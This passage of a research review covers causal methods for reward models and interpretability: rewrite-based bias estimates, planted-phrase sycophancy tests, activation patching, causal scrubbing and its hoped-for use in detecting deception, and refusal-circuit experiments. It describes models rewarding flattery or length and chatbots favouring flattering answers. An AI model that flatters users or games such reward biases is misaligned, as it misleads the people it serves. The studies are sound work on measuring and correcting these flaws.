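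A language model can write the missing version, but it also makes changes that nobody requested. GPT-4o, for example, nearly always corrects typos. To see how much this matters, Reber and colleagues added typos to film reviews that began with a vowel, then estimated the effect of beginning with a vowel, which should be about zero. One such review scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with a consonant but also corrected the typos, and the new version scored −5.6. Comparing the two would suggest that an opening vowel lowers the score by 2 points.

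The remedy is to rewrite the review a second time, reversing the first change, and compare the two rewrites. GPT-4o changed the review back to begin with a vowel, and this version also scored −5.6. Neither rewrite contained typos, so the estimated effect is zero. As Reber and colleagues added more typos to the dataset, the estimate from a single rewrite moved further below zero, while the estimate from two rewrites stayed close to zero. Rewriting 25,000 reviews twice cost about $60.

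The side effects cancel only if the rewriter introduces the same ones in both directions. If a model introduced errors when lengthening an answer but not when shortening it, those errors would not cancel. The proof also assumes that the side effects change the score by the same amount whether or not the answer has the attribute. "Longer" could also mean more padding or more information, depending on the instruction. Reber and colleagues accept that some ambiguity is unavoidable.

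When researchers applied RATE to leading open reward models, they found that response length had a much smaller effect on scores than a simple comparison suggested. They concluded that length bias may be mainly an artefact of earlier measurement methods. The games company NCSOFT had designed one of these models to correct several biases in another, including length bias. By RATE's estimate, the improvement was smaller than it first appeared, and the new model may have started to penalise complexity.

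RATE measures what a reward model favours, but not whether people favour it too. Bharadwaj and colleagues used its double rewrites to create pairs of answers that differed in length, structure, jargon, flattery or vagueness, then had three people judge each of 100 pairs per feature. Overall, the models disagreed with the human majority 39.4% of the time. For reward models, disagreement exceeded 50% on jargon and vagueness but was only about 15% on structure, so people largely shared their preference for lists. Chatbots acting as judges preferred the more flattering answer about 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

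### Causal reward models

*Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) divides causal remedies into those that weaken the influence of unwanted features and those that strengthen the influence of intended ones.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, try to weaken the effect of unwanted features, such as an answer's length, on the reward. They want an answer to get the same reward it would have got at a different length, a property called counterfactual invariance that they take from Veitch and others (2021). They can't observe the same answer at another length, so they penalise the reward model when its rewards for short and long answers have different distributions. One version applies the penalty to all answers together, and a "conditional" version applies it separately to chosen and rejected answers.

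If careful writers produce answers that are both longer and better, a good reward model should score long answers higher on average. Requiring the same distribution of scores at every length would then remove some of the reward for quality. Developers also have to choose which features the method suppresses. A footnote defines "true" causality as "the user's belief about what is true".

To test for flattery, the team added "Yes, you are right." to 80% of the chosen answers and 20% of the rejected ones in a small dataset. After training with a plain reward model, 92.67% of test prompts produced the phrase in all 50 sampled answers. The conditional penalty reduced this to 19.78%, and the general penalty to 62.64%. The effect is large, but the test used only one planted phrase. The user's suggested answer was correct in these prompts, so the test did not measure whether the model would agree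 with a false claim. In a test on film reviews, the conditional penalty reduced bias but made classifications less accurate than the plain model's.

*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces CausalRM, a reward model that can be trained without naming the unwanted features. It splits its representation of an answer into a "causal" part, which determines the reward, and a "non-causal" part. Adversarial training strips the non-causal part of anything that predicts people's choices. The researchers planted the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" in the training data, mostly in chosen answers. A plain reward model's accuracy fell by 11.4 percentage points to 59.2%, while CausalRM's fell by 1.7 points to 70.6%.

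This objective cannot ensure that the part of the representation it labels "causal" contains only causal information. If length helps to predict people's choices, the adversary removes it from the non-causal part, and training encourages the model to keep it in the causal part. Much of the benefit seems to come from compression, which limits how much information the model can retain. An earlier non-causal method that used only compression scored 66.8% on the same test, achieving about two thirds of CausalRM's gain over the plain model.

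*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) introduces Crome, a method that trains reward models to respond more strongly to the intended features of an answer. A language model lists qualities that matter, such as factual accuracy, and rewrites answers to make them better or worse on one of these qualities. Crome also pairs answers with an unrelated question and labels them as tied, to teach the reward model not to reward style alone. It raised average accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, by up to 5.4%, and accuracy in the safety category by up to 13.2%. Crome needs no list of unwanted features, but it depends on the language model identifying the right qualities.

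### Do simpler fixes work as well?

A simpler way to correct for length is to subtract points for it. Wang, Zhao and colleagues compared their method with a plain reward model plus a length penalty, and both causal versions won more often against the starting model than the penalised version did. They show this only in a plot, so the size of the advantage is hard to judge. In Yang and colleagues' mathematics tests, a length penalty would have worsened an existing bias, because the ordinary reward models already scored long solutions lower.

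Yang and colleagues also tested two methods aimed specifically at length, including the one from Wang, Zhao and colleagues. On unfamiliar mathematics problems, these chose the better solution 83.2% and 83.6% of the time, compared with 83.0% for a plain reward model and 85.6% for CausalRM. But when they used the reward models to train a language model, a method with no causal element came close to CausalRM. On familiar types of problem, the language model got 74.0% of final answers right with CausalRM, 72.5% with the non-causal method and 67.8% with the plain reward model.

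More varied data looks like the strongest alternative to causal methods, although the causal literature recommends it too. Bharadwaj and colleagues added comparisons in which the version with an exaggerated feature always lost. This cut disagreement with human judges from 39.4% to 32.5% and left general performance about the same. In their HH-RLHF experiment, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar raised the plain model's accuracy on mismatched prompts from 54.9% to 60.0% by mixing prompts and goals at random. No change to the model's design helped on the unmixed data, so they recommend changing how developers collect preferences, for example by asking people to explain their choices and by generating pairs of answers that differ in one chosen feature. Causal analysis is most useful here for deciding which comparisons to collect.

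Several companies have worked on these methods. Crome comes largely from Google DeepMind, interns at Meta and Alibaba led two of the other projects, and employees of the Chinese social media company Xiaohongshu worked on the click model. The papers present the methods as research, with main results from public datasets and benchmarks, and don't name a released chatbot trained with them. The language models in the main Meta and Alibaba experiments had seven or eight billion parameters, far fewer than the leading systems, although Yang and colleagues also trained a 72-billion-parameter version of CausalRM.

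## How did interpretability come to use causal interventions?

Researchers using RATE change the input text and compare the reward model's scores, without looking inside the model. Interpretability researchers make similar comparisons inside a network. They can do this because a neural network is a known computation, so anyone with a copy can read every activation, set any of them to another value, and rerun the rest of the computation.

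A network is already a structural causal model with all its functions written down, so researchers don't have to worry about unrecorded confounders, as they would with chat logs. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) calls networks "completely closed and controlled systems". But researchers still lack an explanation they can understand. A full list of a network's multiplications accounts for every output, but it doesn't show whether the network follows a rule of logic or relies on a stereotype.

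Some researchers brought causal methods into interpretability from the causality literature. Others, in alignment organisations, started from the practice of disabling parts of a network to see whether the network still worked.

### Mediation analysis in a language model

In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) applied Pearl's direct and indirect effects mainly to GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. They repeated his example, in which a drug affects patients partly by causing headaches that lead them to take aspirin, and treated a neuron or an attention head as the mediator, like the aspirin.

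Their subject was gender stereotypes. In their example, after the words "The nurse said that", the model gives "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. If "man" replaces "nurse", the probabilities are 31.5% and 2.4%, a ratio of 13.1. The total effect is the proportional change in the ratio:

13.1 / 0.14 − 1 ≈ 92.6.

To find how much of this effect passes through one neuron, the researchers run the model on "man" and record the neuron's activation. They then run it on "nurse" with the neuron set to the recorded value. The resulting change in the ratio is the natural indirect effect. To find the natural direct effect, they run the model on "man" with the neuron held at its "nurse" value.

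On a set of sentences about who a pronoun refers to, changing 10 of the 144 attention heads in the small version of GPT-2 had as much effect as changing all 144. The effect wasn't concentrated in a few heads in a network with random weights, so training must have produced this concentration. The heads also acted largely independently, since the sum of their separate effects was within about 11% of the effect of changing them all together.

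Vig and colleagues cite Pearl's 2001 article for their method and for the definitions of direct and indirect effects. Their work came from research on language processing and bias, not from alignment, and they also cite Kusner's group on counterfactual fairness. They describe mediation analysis as unexplored for interpreting deep language models, though Zhao and Hastie had applied it to simpler models in 2019.

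### Simplifying a causal model

Mediation analysis can show that a head matters without showing what the head computes. Causal abstraction addresses that question by comparing the network with a simpler causal model. Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, worked out several definitions of when a simple model is faithful to a detailed one. Let L be the detailed model and H the simple one. Let τ translate states of L into states of H, and let ω translate interventions on L into interventions on H. The central condition is that, for every permitted intervention i,

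τ(result of L under i) = result of H under ω(i).

In words, intervening and then simplifying gives the same result as simplifying and then intervening.

Beckers and Halpern give the example of an election with 99 voters and two advertisements. The detailed model contains every vote, while the simple model contains only the totals for three groups of voters and who won. To predict what an advertisement would do, an analyst could work out all 99 votes and add them up by group, or apply the advertisement directly to the simple model. Both methods must give the same predictions. Beckers and Halpern allow interventions only on the advertisements, because it is unclear what change to the simple model would correspond to changing one person's vote.

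Simplification can also lose information that matters. If three variables affect an outcome differently and we replace them with their sum, two settings with the same sum could lead to different outcomes.

Beckers worked in a philosophy department, and Halpern is a computer scientist who has written about causation with Pearl. Their paper is about causal models in general, but it acknowledges a grant from Open Philanthropy, so a funder of AI safety research was already supporting work on causality.

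### Swapping one part of a calculation

At Stanford, Geiger, Lu, Thomas Icard and Christopher Potts turned this condition into an experiment on neural networks. Icard, a philosopher, later wrote *Comparing Causal Frameworks* with Duligur Ibeling, so the two fields share an author as well as citations.

Suppose a network adds three numbers, and a researcher believes that one part of it holds the sum of the first two. On the input (1, 2, 3) the network outputs 6. The researcher runs it on (4, 5, 6) and saves the state of that part, which should represent 9. The next step is to run the network on (1, 2, 3) again, but with the saved state inserted. If the hypothesis is right, the network will add 9 to the original third number and output 9 + 3 = 12. This is an interchange intervention. Other hypotheses about the same part imply different answers:

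| What the part holds | Output after the swap |
|---|---|
| The sum of the first two numbers | 9 + 3 = 12 |
| Only the first number | 4 + 2 + 3 = 9 |
| The sum of all three, which the network then outputs | 15 |
| Nothing that affects the output | 6 |

A single swap could give 12 by coincidence. If each of the three numbers is a whole number from 0 to 9, there are 1,000 possible inputs and a million ordered pairs of inputs, and Geiger and colleagues require the prediction to hold for every pair. If the part that holds the third number also passes the corresponding test, the simple model is an abstraction of the network. For larger networks, researchers test a sample of swaps and report the interchange intervention accuracy, which is the share of swaps in which the network's output matches the simple model's.

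A probe could not establish this, because it might detect the third number in the part's activations even if the network never used the copy stored there. The 2021 paper constructs a small network in which a probe finds information that has no effect on the output.

Geiger and colleagues then tested two trained networks on whether one sentence follows from, contradicts or is neutral towards another, using sentences that combined words such as "every", "no" and "not". A network based on BERT, an early language model from Google, got 88% right, compared with 46% for an older design. The researchers searched each network for parts that behaved like the intermediate steps of a logical procedure for solving the task. They found some of the steps in the BERT network and none in the other. In *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021), Geiger's group reversed the process,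 training a network until swaps had the effects that a chosen causal model predicts.

### Patching in alignment research

Researchers in alignment organisations used a simpler method called ablation. They disabled part of a network, often by setting its activations to zero or to their average, and measured how much performance fell. Anthropic's researchers had ablated induction heads, which help a model continue a repeated phrase. For example, after "Nathan and Mary went to the store. N", these heads make "athan" more likely.

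Zeroing an activation can put a network into a state it never enters in normal use. Activation patching avoids this by replacing the activation with one from another real input, which is the same operation as an interchange intervention. Causal tracing, which Kevin Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022, is a similar method that adds random noise to the input's representation and then restores the original activations in one part of the network at a time.

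Path patching goes further and targets a connection between parts. Kevin Wang and colleagues introduced it in 2022, and Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended it to any set of paths. They all worked at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Their simplest illustration is a network with two layers, f₀ and f₁, in which each layer adds its result to what it received:

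output = f₁(f₀(x) + x) + f₀(x) + x.

The result of f₀ reaches the output both directly and through f₁, so swapping it would change both routes. To test whether f₁ uses it, the researchers make a separate copy of f₀ for each route and give a different input only to the copy that feeds f₁.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues note that this is Pearl's path-specific effect and cite his work for it. The copying also shows why the limit that Avin and colleagues proved for experiments on people does not apply to networks. A researcher can calculate f₀ on two inputs and send each result down a different path.

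### Causal scrubbing

In December 2022, Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* proposed a way to test a complete explanation of a network's behaviour and give it a single score. A researcher writes the explanation as a simple graph and states which part of the network corresponds to each node. The algorithm then swaps as many activations as it can, using only swaps that the explanation implies are harmless.

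Suppose the adding network's input is (1, 2, 3). The part that supposedly holds the sum of the first two numbers can take its state from (2, 1, 7) or (0, 3, 8), whose first two numbers also add up to 3. The part that supposedly holds the third number can take its state from (9, 9, 3). If the hypothesis is right, the output will still be 6. Causal scrubbing would never insert the state from (4, 5, 6), since the hypothesis implies that this would change the answer. An interchange intervention tests whether the output changes as predicted, whereas causal scrubbing tests whether it stays the same.

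The algorithm works backwards from the output, repeating the procedure for everything that feeds into each part. If one part feeds into several others, the algorithm treats it as several copies, one for each route, which turns the network into a tree. Each copy can receive a different input. One explanation in the post combined up to 51 inputs in a single run. The computation required can grow exponentially with the size of the explanation.

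Redwood's researchers tried the method on a small network that checks whether brackets are balanced. They had a general claim about which heads matter and two detailed claims about how those heads work. The network kept 88% of its performance when they tested the general claim with the first detailed claim, 84% with the second, and 72% with both. They also tested a standard account of induction heads in a two-layer language model, which kept only 35% of its performance. When they revised the account to let information travel along more routes, the model kept 86%.

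Redwood's researchers wanted to do more than check human explanations. They hoped that a future algorithm could search for explanations of why a trusted model and an untrusted one take similar actions, and detect deception from the form of the explanation, even if nobody understood its content.

### How independent was the discovery?

The causal scrubbing post discusses ablation studies, causal tracing and work on "heuristic explanations" from Christiano's research organisation. It omits the Stanford papers. One reader commented that the method seemed very similar to Stanford's. A member of the Redwood team replied that it was "a pretty different algorithm" for a related problem.

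Erik Jenner, an alignment researcher who was developing a third approach, thought Redwood's and Stanford's methods had the same basic idea, but he listed four differences: Redwood's explanations could have a simpler type of output than the network, the two groups measured errors differently, Stanford's swaps could change the values in the explanation, and Stanford's method swapped one part at a time. Another reader pointed to a paper that Geiger's group had released in January 2023 and argued that only the difference in permitted swaps remained. Jenner replied that the error measures probably still differed too, and realised that he had overlooked the effect of copying parts into a tree.

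The omission came up again in the comments on *EIS V: Blind Spots in AI Safety Interpretability Research*, a February 2023 post by MIT researcher Stephen Casper. Casper accused the AI safety interpretability community of reinventing and renaming other people's work, but he praised causal scrubbing. A commenter suggested that causal scrubbing might be another case of duplicated effort, and quoted Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations*, which traces the Stanford group's theory to Beckers and Halpern. Someone from the Redwood team replied that they had been "quite familiar" with Geiger's work before writing the causal scrubbing post, thought it importantly different, and had apparently forgotten to cite it.

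That answer rules out a clear case of independent discovery, but it doesn't prove borrowing, because the team may have read the Stanford papers after devising the method. Redwood itself credits Wang and colleagues' study of GPT-2 as a strong inspiration. The gap in citation was also short, since by April 2023 Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues were citing both Pearl and Geiger on the first page of their paper.

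After discussions with Geiger, Jenner worked with Egor Zverev and Adrià Garriga-Alonso, one of the inventors of causal scrubbing, to compare the methods in detail. They showed that each method accepts some explanations that another rejects.

An explanation that claims too much can pass causal scrubbing. Suppose someone claims that both parts of the adding network hold a complete copy of the input, and that the network outputs the sum of the three numbers in the first copy. Causal scrubbing can then swap a part's state only with its state on an identical input, which changes nothing, so the false claim gets a perfect score. An interchange intervention shows that the claim is false, because after the swap from (4, 5, 6) the network outputs 12, not the 15 that the claim implies.

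The early Stanford method had the opposite weakness. Suppose a network has five identical parts that each check whether a number is between 5 and 10, and it outputs yes if at least three checks succeed. A false explanation could be that two parts check only whether the number is at least 5, two check only whether it is at most 10, the fifth checks both, and the network outputs yes if at least four checks succeed. This explanation correctly predicts the result of every swap of a single part.

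Causal scrubbing swaps all five parts at once. Suppose the possible inputs are 1, 7 and 18. When the input is 7, the false explanation lets the first two parts each take their state from a run on 7 or 18, and the next two from a run on 7 or 1. The network then outputs yes in only 11 of 16 cases instead of all 16, so the explanation fails. The newer Stanford method also rejects it, because it can swap several parts together.

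Both methods also check only the network's final output. If a network always gives the same answer, an explanation can include invented intermediate steps and still pass either test. The explanation would fail full causal abstraction, which also applies to the intermediate steps.

### A common theory

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, May 2025) presents a theory that covers activation patching, path patching, mediation analysis, causal scrubbing and several other methods. In this theory, mediation analysis is a test of a three-step chain from input to mediator to output. If the indirect effect through a set of activations always equals the total effect, the chain needs no direct arrow from input to output. Path patching is a series of nested swaps, in which the inserted state comes from a run that already contains a swap.

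Causal scrubbing is harder to describe as causal abstraction because it uses the researcher's simple model only to choose inputs and never intervenes on that model. Geiger and colleagues therefore represent it with a much smaller model that contains the input, the output and a switch for whether scrubbing has taken place. In their terms, a good score means that scrubbing preserves the network's behaviour, which is a weaker result than showing that the proposed explanation is a causal abstraction of the network.

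The 2025 paper also extends the theory to concepts spread over several neurons. In one example, two neurons together store two yes-or-no values, but rotated by 20 degrees. If the first value is 1 and the second is 0, the neurons' activations are about 0.94 and −0.34. If the first is 0 and the second is 1, the activations are about 0.34 and 0.94. Swapping one neuron would disturb both values, so the researcher undoes the rotation, swaps one value and rotates the result back. Beckers and Halpern's definition groups whole variables together, so it could not handle this case without the extra translation step.

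By then the two lines of work shared authors as well as a mathematical language, though a shared language doesn't prove shared origins. Aryaman Arora co-wrote both Redwood's path patching paper and the 2025 theory. Geiger, Goldowsky-Dill and Garriga-Alonso all co-wrote *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) with researchers from Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

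### What researchers use in 2026

Activation patching has become the standard method. In *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), Stefan Heimersheim and Neel Nanda treat interchange intervention, causal tracing, resample ablation and causal mediation analysis as other names for it. Alignment researchers now routinely credit the causal literature. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) calls patching a variant of causal mediation analysis and cites Vig and Pearl. *AtP* (2024) cites even earlier work, a 1992 paper by Robins and Greenland.

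*AtP* aims to make patching faster. Testing every part of a large model requires a separate run for each one. Attribution patching instead estimates all the effects at once from the network's gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to small changes in each activation. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recommends this as a quick first pass, followed by exact patching of the most promising parts. It also promises "definitive causal claims", which exact patching alone cannot guarantee.

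*PatchLens* (2026) teaches activation patching to people outside the field. A model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The user inserts an activation from the first run into the second and checks whether the answer moves towards "Paris".

Causal scrubbing has had less success. Buck Shlegeris, one of its inventors, later wrote that few people had built on it, partly because it was awkward to implement and made researchers' explanations look bad. A commenter replied that people had used it on a number of small models. Shlegeris considered its negative results the main contribution, and they helped persuade Redwood to give up interpretability research within months. Resample ablation, the method causal scrubbing uses to disable parts of a model, spread more widely. *The Hydra Effect* (2023), for example, uses it and credits the causal scrubbing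 team.

Researchers are still bringing in ideas from causal inference. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways of patching. In "denoising", a researcher runs the model on an altered prompt and inserts an activation from the original. "Noising" is the reverse, inserting an activation from the altered prompt into a run on the original. Denoising measures the "pure" indirect effect and noising the "total" one, though many people treat them as two versions of one measurement. Suppose that, as with Pearl's drug and aspirin, a network produced an answer only when a certain head and the rest of the network both received the original prompt. Noising would attribute the full effect to that head, and denoising would attribute none of it.

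The gap between the two measures is an interaction effect, a standard quantity in mediation analysis. Vaidvanathan and colleagues prove that it is small when the two prompts put the network into similar states. When the prompts differed only in whether one word was singular or plural, the two measures ranked attention heads almost identically, with a correlation of 0.996. With less similar prompts, the correlation fell as low as 0.10. This explains why Vig and colleagues saw so little interaction in their 2020 study of attention heads, in which they changed only a single pronoun.

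## Do interpretability experiments support the causal claims drawn from them?

Activation patching shows that changing part of a network changes its output. Researchers often draw larger conclusions from it, for example that they have found the circuit for a task or the place where a model represents honesty. Two position papers from 2026 criticize interpretability researchers for using the terms of causal inference without adopting its practice of stating assumptions.

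Lin and Liu's *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (2026) compares mechanistic interpretability with econometrics. Economists still argue about whether a study has identified an effect, but they expect researchers to state the assumptions behind the claim, so critics know what to attack. Lin and Liu want interpretability papers to do the same. They say activation patching usually relies on three assumptions: that the components under study include every route by which the network produces the behaviour, that swapping activations does not open a route the network normally leaves unused, and that the score measures the behaviour of interest.

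The other paper is by Joshi and colleagues, who thank a 2025 causality workshop for helping to bring them together. They want researchers to state the estimand, the interventions they have in mind, and the rival explanations their evidence cannot rule out.

### What a refusal experiment can show

Joshi and colleagues use their refusal example to show how far each kind of evidence goes.

| Finding | What it supports | What it leaves open |
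|---|---|---|
| A probe predicts refusal from a layer's activations | The layer contains information about refusal | Whether the model uses that information |
| Replacing the activations changes how often the model refuses | Changing this layer changes refusal on the tested prompts | Whether this is the only mechanism, and whether it works against new jailbreaks |
| For one harmful prompt that the model answered, a certain change makes it refuse | That change would have prevented this failure | Whether the change would work on other prompts |

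A probe can succeed because of a confounder inside the network. Suppose an earlier layer detects that a prompt mentions weapons, and this affects both the layer under study and, by a separate path, whether the model refuses. The studied layer's activations would then predict refusal without causing it. Replacing those activations would reveal this, because the refusal rate would stay the same.

A successful replacement shows only that the chosen components are enough to change the behaviour. Other components may be enough too, so the experiment doesn't justify calling the chosen ones "the refusal circuit". Joshi and colleagues recommend also testing whether the behaviour disappears without the chosen components.

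Counterfactual claims about models have been called "largely unverifiable without controlled supervision". That seems too strong for claims about a single prompt, because anyone with a copy of the model can rerun the prompt with one activation changed. It is much harder to establish what the activation represents, or whether the result will hold for other prompts.

### How common are overstated claims?

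Joshi and colleagues ran a pilot study of 50 interpretability papers. A language model extracted 186 claims and compared the level of Pearl's hierarchy each method could reach with the level the wording implied. Of the 185 claims it could score, 53.5% (95% confidence interval about 44% to 63%) used wording stronger than the evidence. Typically, an overstated claim described a patching result by saying that a component "encodes" something, or that the researchers had found "the" circuit.

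The result depends on how one reads words like "encodes". Joshi and colleagues treat it as a counterfactual claim, but many researchers use it to mean only that a probe can find the information. When the team reclassified 12 claims that seemed to rest on conventional phrasing alone, the share fell to 47%. Seven language models classified all the claims and agreed moderately well, but they were trained on much of the same literature and could have picked up its conventions. Joshi and colleagues say that nobody should cite the figure as evidence that the findings are untrustworthy.

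Lin and Liu checked a hand-picked sample of 10 papers for stated identification assumptions. None had a section on them, six discussed them in part, and four did not state any. Five papers offered a validation score as support for a causal claim without separately explaining why the score supported it, and three did so in part. For example, a paper might report that patching a circuit has a large effect without explaining why the effect could not have come through another pathway. The two papers that separated the validation score from the justification for the causal claim were both critiques of existing methods.

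Two people then coded 30 papers using only titles, abstracts and publication details, and again found no section on identification assumptions. An abstract cannot contain such a section and would rarely mention one, so this result tells us almost nothing about the papers themselves. The coders judged that 19 to 26 of the papers substituted a validation score, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved disagreements. Those disagreements were common. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect, the coders' agreement was 0.43 on substitution and 0.26 on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions.

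The 10-paper audit is better evidence because its coder searched the main texts. But the sample is small, only one person coded it, and Lin and Liu do not present it as an estimate for the whole field. A paper that leaves an assumption unstated can also still be right if the assumption holds, which researchers can test.

### A patch that opens an unused route

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how a patch can have the predicted effect for the wrong reason. Their simplest example is a network that outputs whatever number it receives. It has three hidden units. The first stores the input, but has no connection to the output. The second is always zero, although changing it would change the output. The third carries the input to the output:

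output = 2h₂ + h₃.

On an input of 1 the units hold (1, 0, 1), and on an input of 5 they hold (5, 0, 5). Suppose a researcher thinks the network stores its input in the sum h₁ + h₂. To test this, the researcher runs the network on 1 but sets that sum to 5, its value on an input of 5, and leaves the difference h₁ − h₂ at 1. The first unit then becomes 3 and the second becomes 2, so the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as the hypothesis predicts. Yet in normal use neither unit contributes to the output, because the first is disconnected from it and the second stays at 0. The patch changed the output by using information from the first unit to activate the second.

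Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that in such a simple network, the distinction between working and dormant parts depends on the choice of coordinates. They therefore looked for the same effect in the small version of GPT-2, using a task that Kevin Wang and colleagues had already studied. The model reads a sentence in which Mary and John go to a store and John gives a bottle of milk to someone, and it should complete the sentence with "Mary". Wang's group had found attention heads that pass later heads the position of the repeated name so that those heads ignore it.

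Makelov and colleagues swapped activations between prompts that gave the two names in opposite orders, trying to make the model answer "John". They used a search method from Geiger's group to find the single direction in a layer's activations (a weighted combination of neurons, such as h₁ + h₂) that did this best. They then measured how much of the model's preference for the right name disappeared. A score above 100% means the model favoured the wrong name on average.

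| What they swapped | Preference lost |
|---|---|
| All the neurons in one layer | −8% |
| The best direction in that layer | 46.7% |
| The same direction, without the part that cannot affect the output | 13.5% |
| The best direction in the residual stream | 140.7% |
| The same direction, without the corresponding part | 127.5% |

Swapping the whole layer slightly helped the model to answer correctly, but swapping one direction within the layer removed almost half of its preference for the correct answer. Most of that effect vanished when Makelov and colleagues removed the part of the direction that cannot affect the output, which should have made no difference if the model were using the direction. In the residual stream, a running total to which each layer adds its result, the direction kept nearly all of its effect after the same removal, and other experiments supported the view that the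 model uses it. They conclude that swapping directions can work, but that a change in the output is not enough to show that the model uses a direction.

Another possible explanation is that the layer contains two signals about the names that normally cancel out, and the patch exposed a real signal by disturbing only one of them. Makelov and colleagues find this implausible because their results suggest that such a pair would have to exist in every layer of this kind between two communicating components.

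Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) responded within months. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, they argued that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under this definition, and that the illusions seen in practice came from how Makelov's team had trained and evaluated the method. They also said that the examples had "undoubtedly pushed the field of interpretability forward". Lin and Liu list Geiger himself as a co-author of the 2024 conference version of Makelov's paper.

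The disagreement is partly about what an explanation is for. A direction that works through a dormant route can still be used to influence the model, although this one changed the model's answer in just 4.2% of cases. It would mislead someone who wants to know how the model normally completes the sentence. The example also shows why it would help to state the assumption that a patch activates no dormant route. But Lin and Liu unfairly fault Wang's group for never engaging with a concern that Makelov's team raised a year after Wang's study.

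### Many explanations for one network

Even the result of a patch that uses the network's normal routes may fit several explanations. For example, a network could compute XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1, in more than one way. It could compute "either input, but not both", or it could check for "the first without the second" and "the second without the first", then combine the answers. The outputs are identical, but the intermediate steps are different.

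Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR. The network was small enough to check every possible sub-network, and they found 85 that compute XOR perfectly on their own. The neurons in each of these could be read as logic gates in about 536 consistent ways on average, which makes 45,543 explanations in all.

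This test is fairly weak, because a sub-network that can do the job alone may not be the one the full network relies on. Méloux and colleagues also used interchange interventions, which replace some of the network's activations with those from another input and test whether the output changes as a proposed procedure predicts. They took two candidate procedures for XOR and searched for neurons that could hold the results of the intermediate steps. Both procedures passed with perfect scores, and they found 159 distinct ways to match them to the network.

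In further experiments, the median number of sub-network explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, presumably because the network had less spare capacity, but still left more than one explanation. Choosing the simplest explanation did not narrow them to one either.

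All of these networks were tiny compared with a language model. Méloux and colleagues also found 3,209 working sub-networks in the last layers of a somewhat larger network trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, but those layers were also very small. They accept that larger models might behave differently, but argue that anyone who believes this should show why.

In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) found a related problem in causal abstraction that is not limited to small networks. When a concept is spread over several neurons, a swap requires translating the activations into new coordinates, for instance by undoing a rotation. Sutter and colleagues proved that if the translation can be any reversible function, then under fairly weak assumptions any network can be matched perfectly to any algorithm.

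If different inputs produce different activations, the activations contain enough information to recover the input, so a sufficiently powerful translator can carry out the algorithm itself. Even a perfect score would therefore not show that the network carries out the algorithm.

The team demonstrated this with untrained language models with random weights. On the task with Mary and John, their translators achieved an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%. The team also matched the algorithm to small trained models that cannot do the task. As training progressed, however, simpler translators could produce a perfect match, so the complexity of the translator may be informative.

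Allowing only linear translations, such as rotations, prevents the problem. Most studies already do this, but there is growing evidence that models store some information in non-linear ways, which these studies would miss. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow. The accuracy of the swaps therefore supports a causal claim only if we also assume something about how networks store information.

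Another proposal sets rules for which changes of description preserve an explanation's meaning, and treats explanations that differ only in those ways as the same. Joshi and colleagues think this complements their approach, but they object that it does not yet explain how breaking the rules leads to practical failures, and that favouring changes humans find natural could hide structure that is important to how the model works.

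### Features that depend on the dictionary

Researchers who do not start with a hypothesis often use a sparse autoencoder. This is a small network that rewrites a model's activations as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large dictionary. Researchers then label each feature by looking at the text that activates it. Training minimises

reconstruction error + λ × a penalty for using many features at once.

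Joshi and colleagues point out that without the penalty, any reversible remixing of the features would reconstruct the activations equally well, so one dictionary could separate speech from music while another blended them. The penalty rules out many of these alternatives, but nothing guarantees that only one remains or that the resulting dictionary matches the concepts the model uses.

The sparsity penalty can even favour the wrong dictionary. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. Six features would be enough, one for each colour and one for each shape. But an autoencoder with nine features could have one for every combination, and a blue square would then activate one feature instead of two. The penalty favours the combinations, although they add no information.

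*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this happens in practice by training autoencoders of different sizes on the same layer of GPT-2 and comparing the directions of their features. Of the 1,536 features in one autoencoder, 657 (43%) had no close match in another with 768 features. Adding those 657 features to the smaller autoencoder reduced its reconstruction error by almost 10%, so they contained information that it lacked.

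Lin and Liu give the share of missing features as about a third. The figure seems to come from Bussmann and Leask's *Stitching SAEs of different sizes* (2024), an earlier post on the same experiments. That post says 35% in its summary but also counts 657 of 1,536, which is about 43%. The exact share matters less because it depends on the threshold for a close match, which the researchers chose "somewhat arbitrarily". Of the 879 features above the threshold, 281 also improved the smaller dictionary.

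Leask and colleagues then trained a second autoencoder on the features of a much larger dictionary, to see whether those features would break into parts. A feature for Albert Einstein split into parts for scientists, famous people and Germany, among others. Given descriptions of a feature's parts, a language model picked the right feature from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. But the second autoencoder accounted for only 55% of the variation among the features, so these parts are far from a full description.

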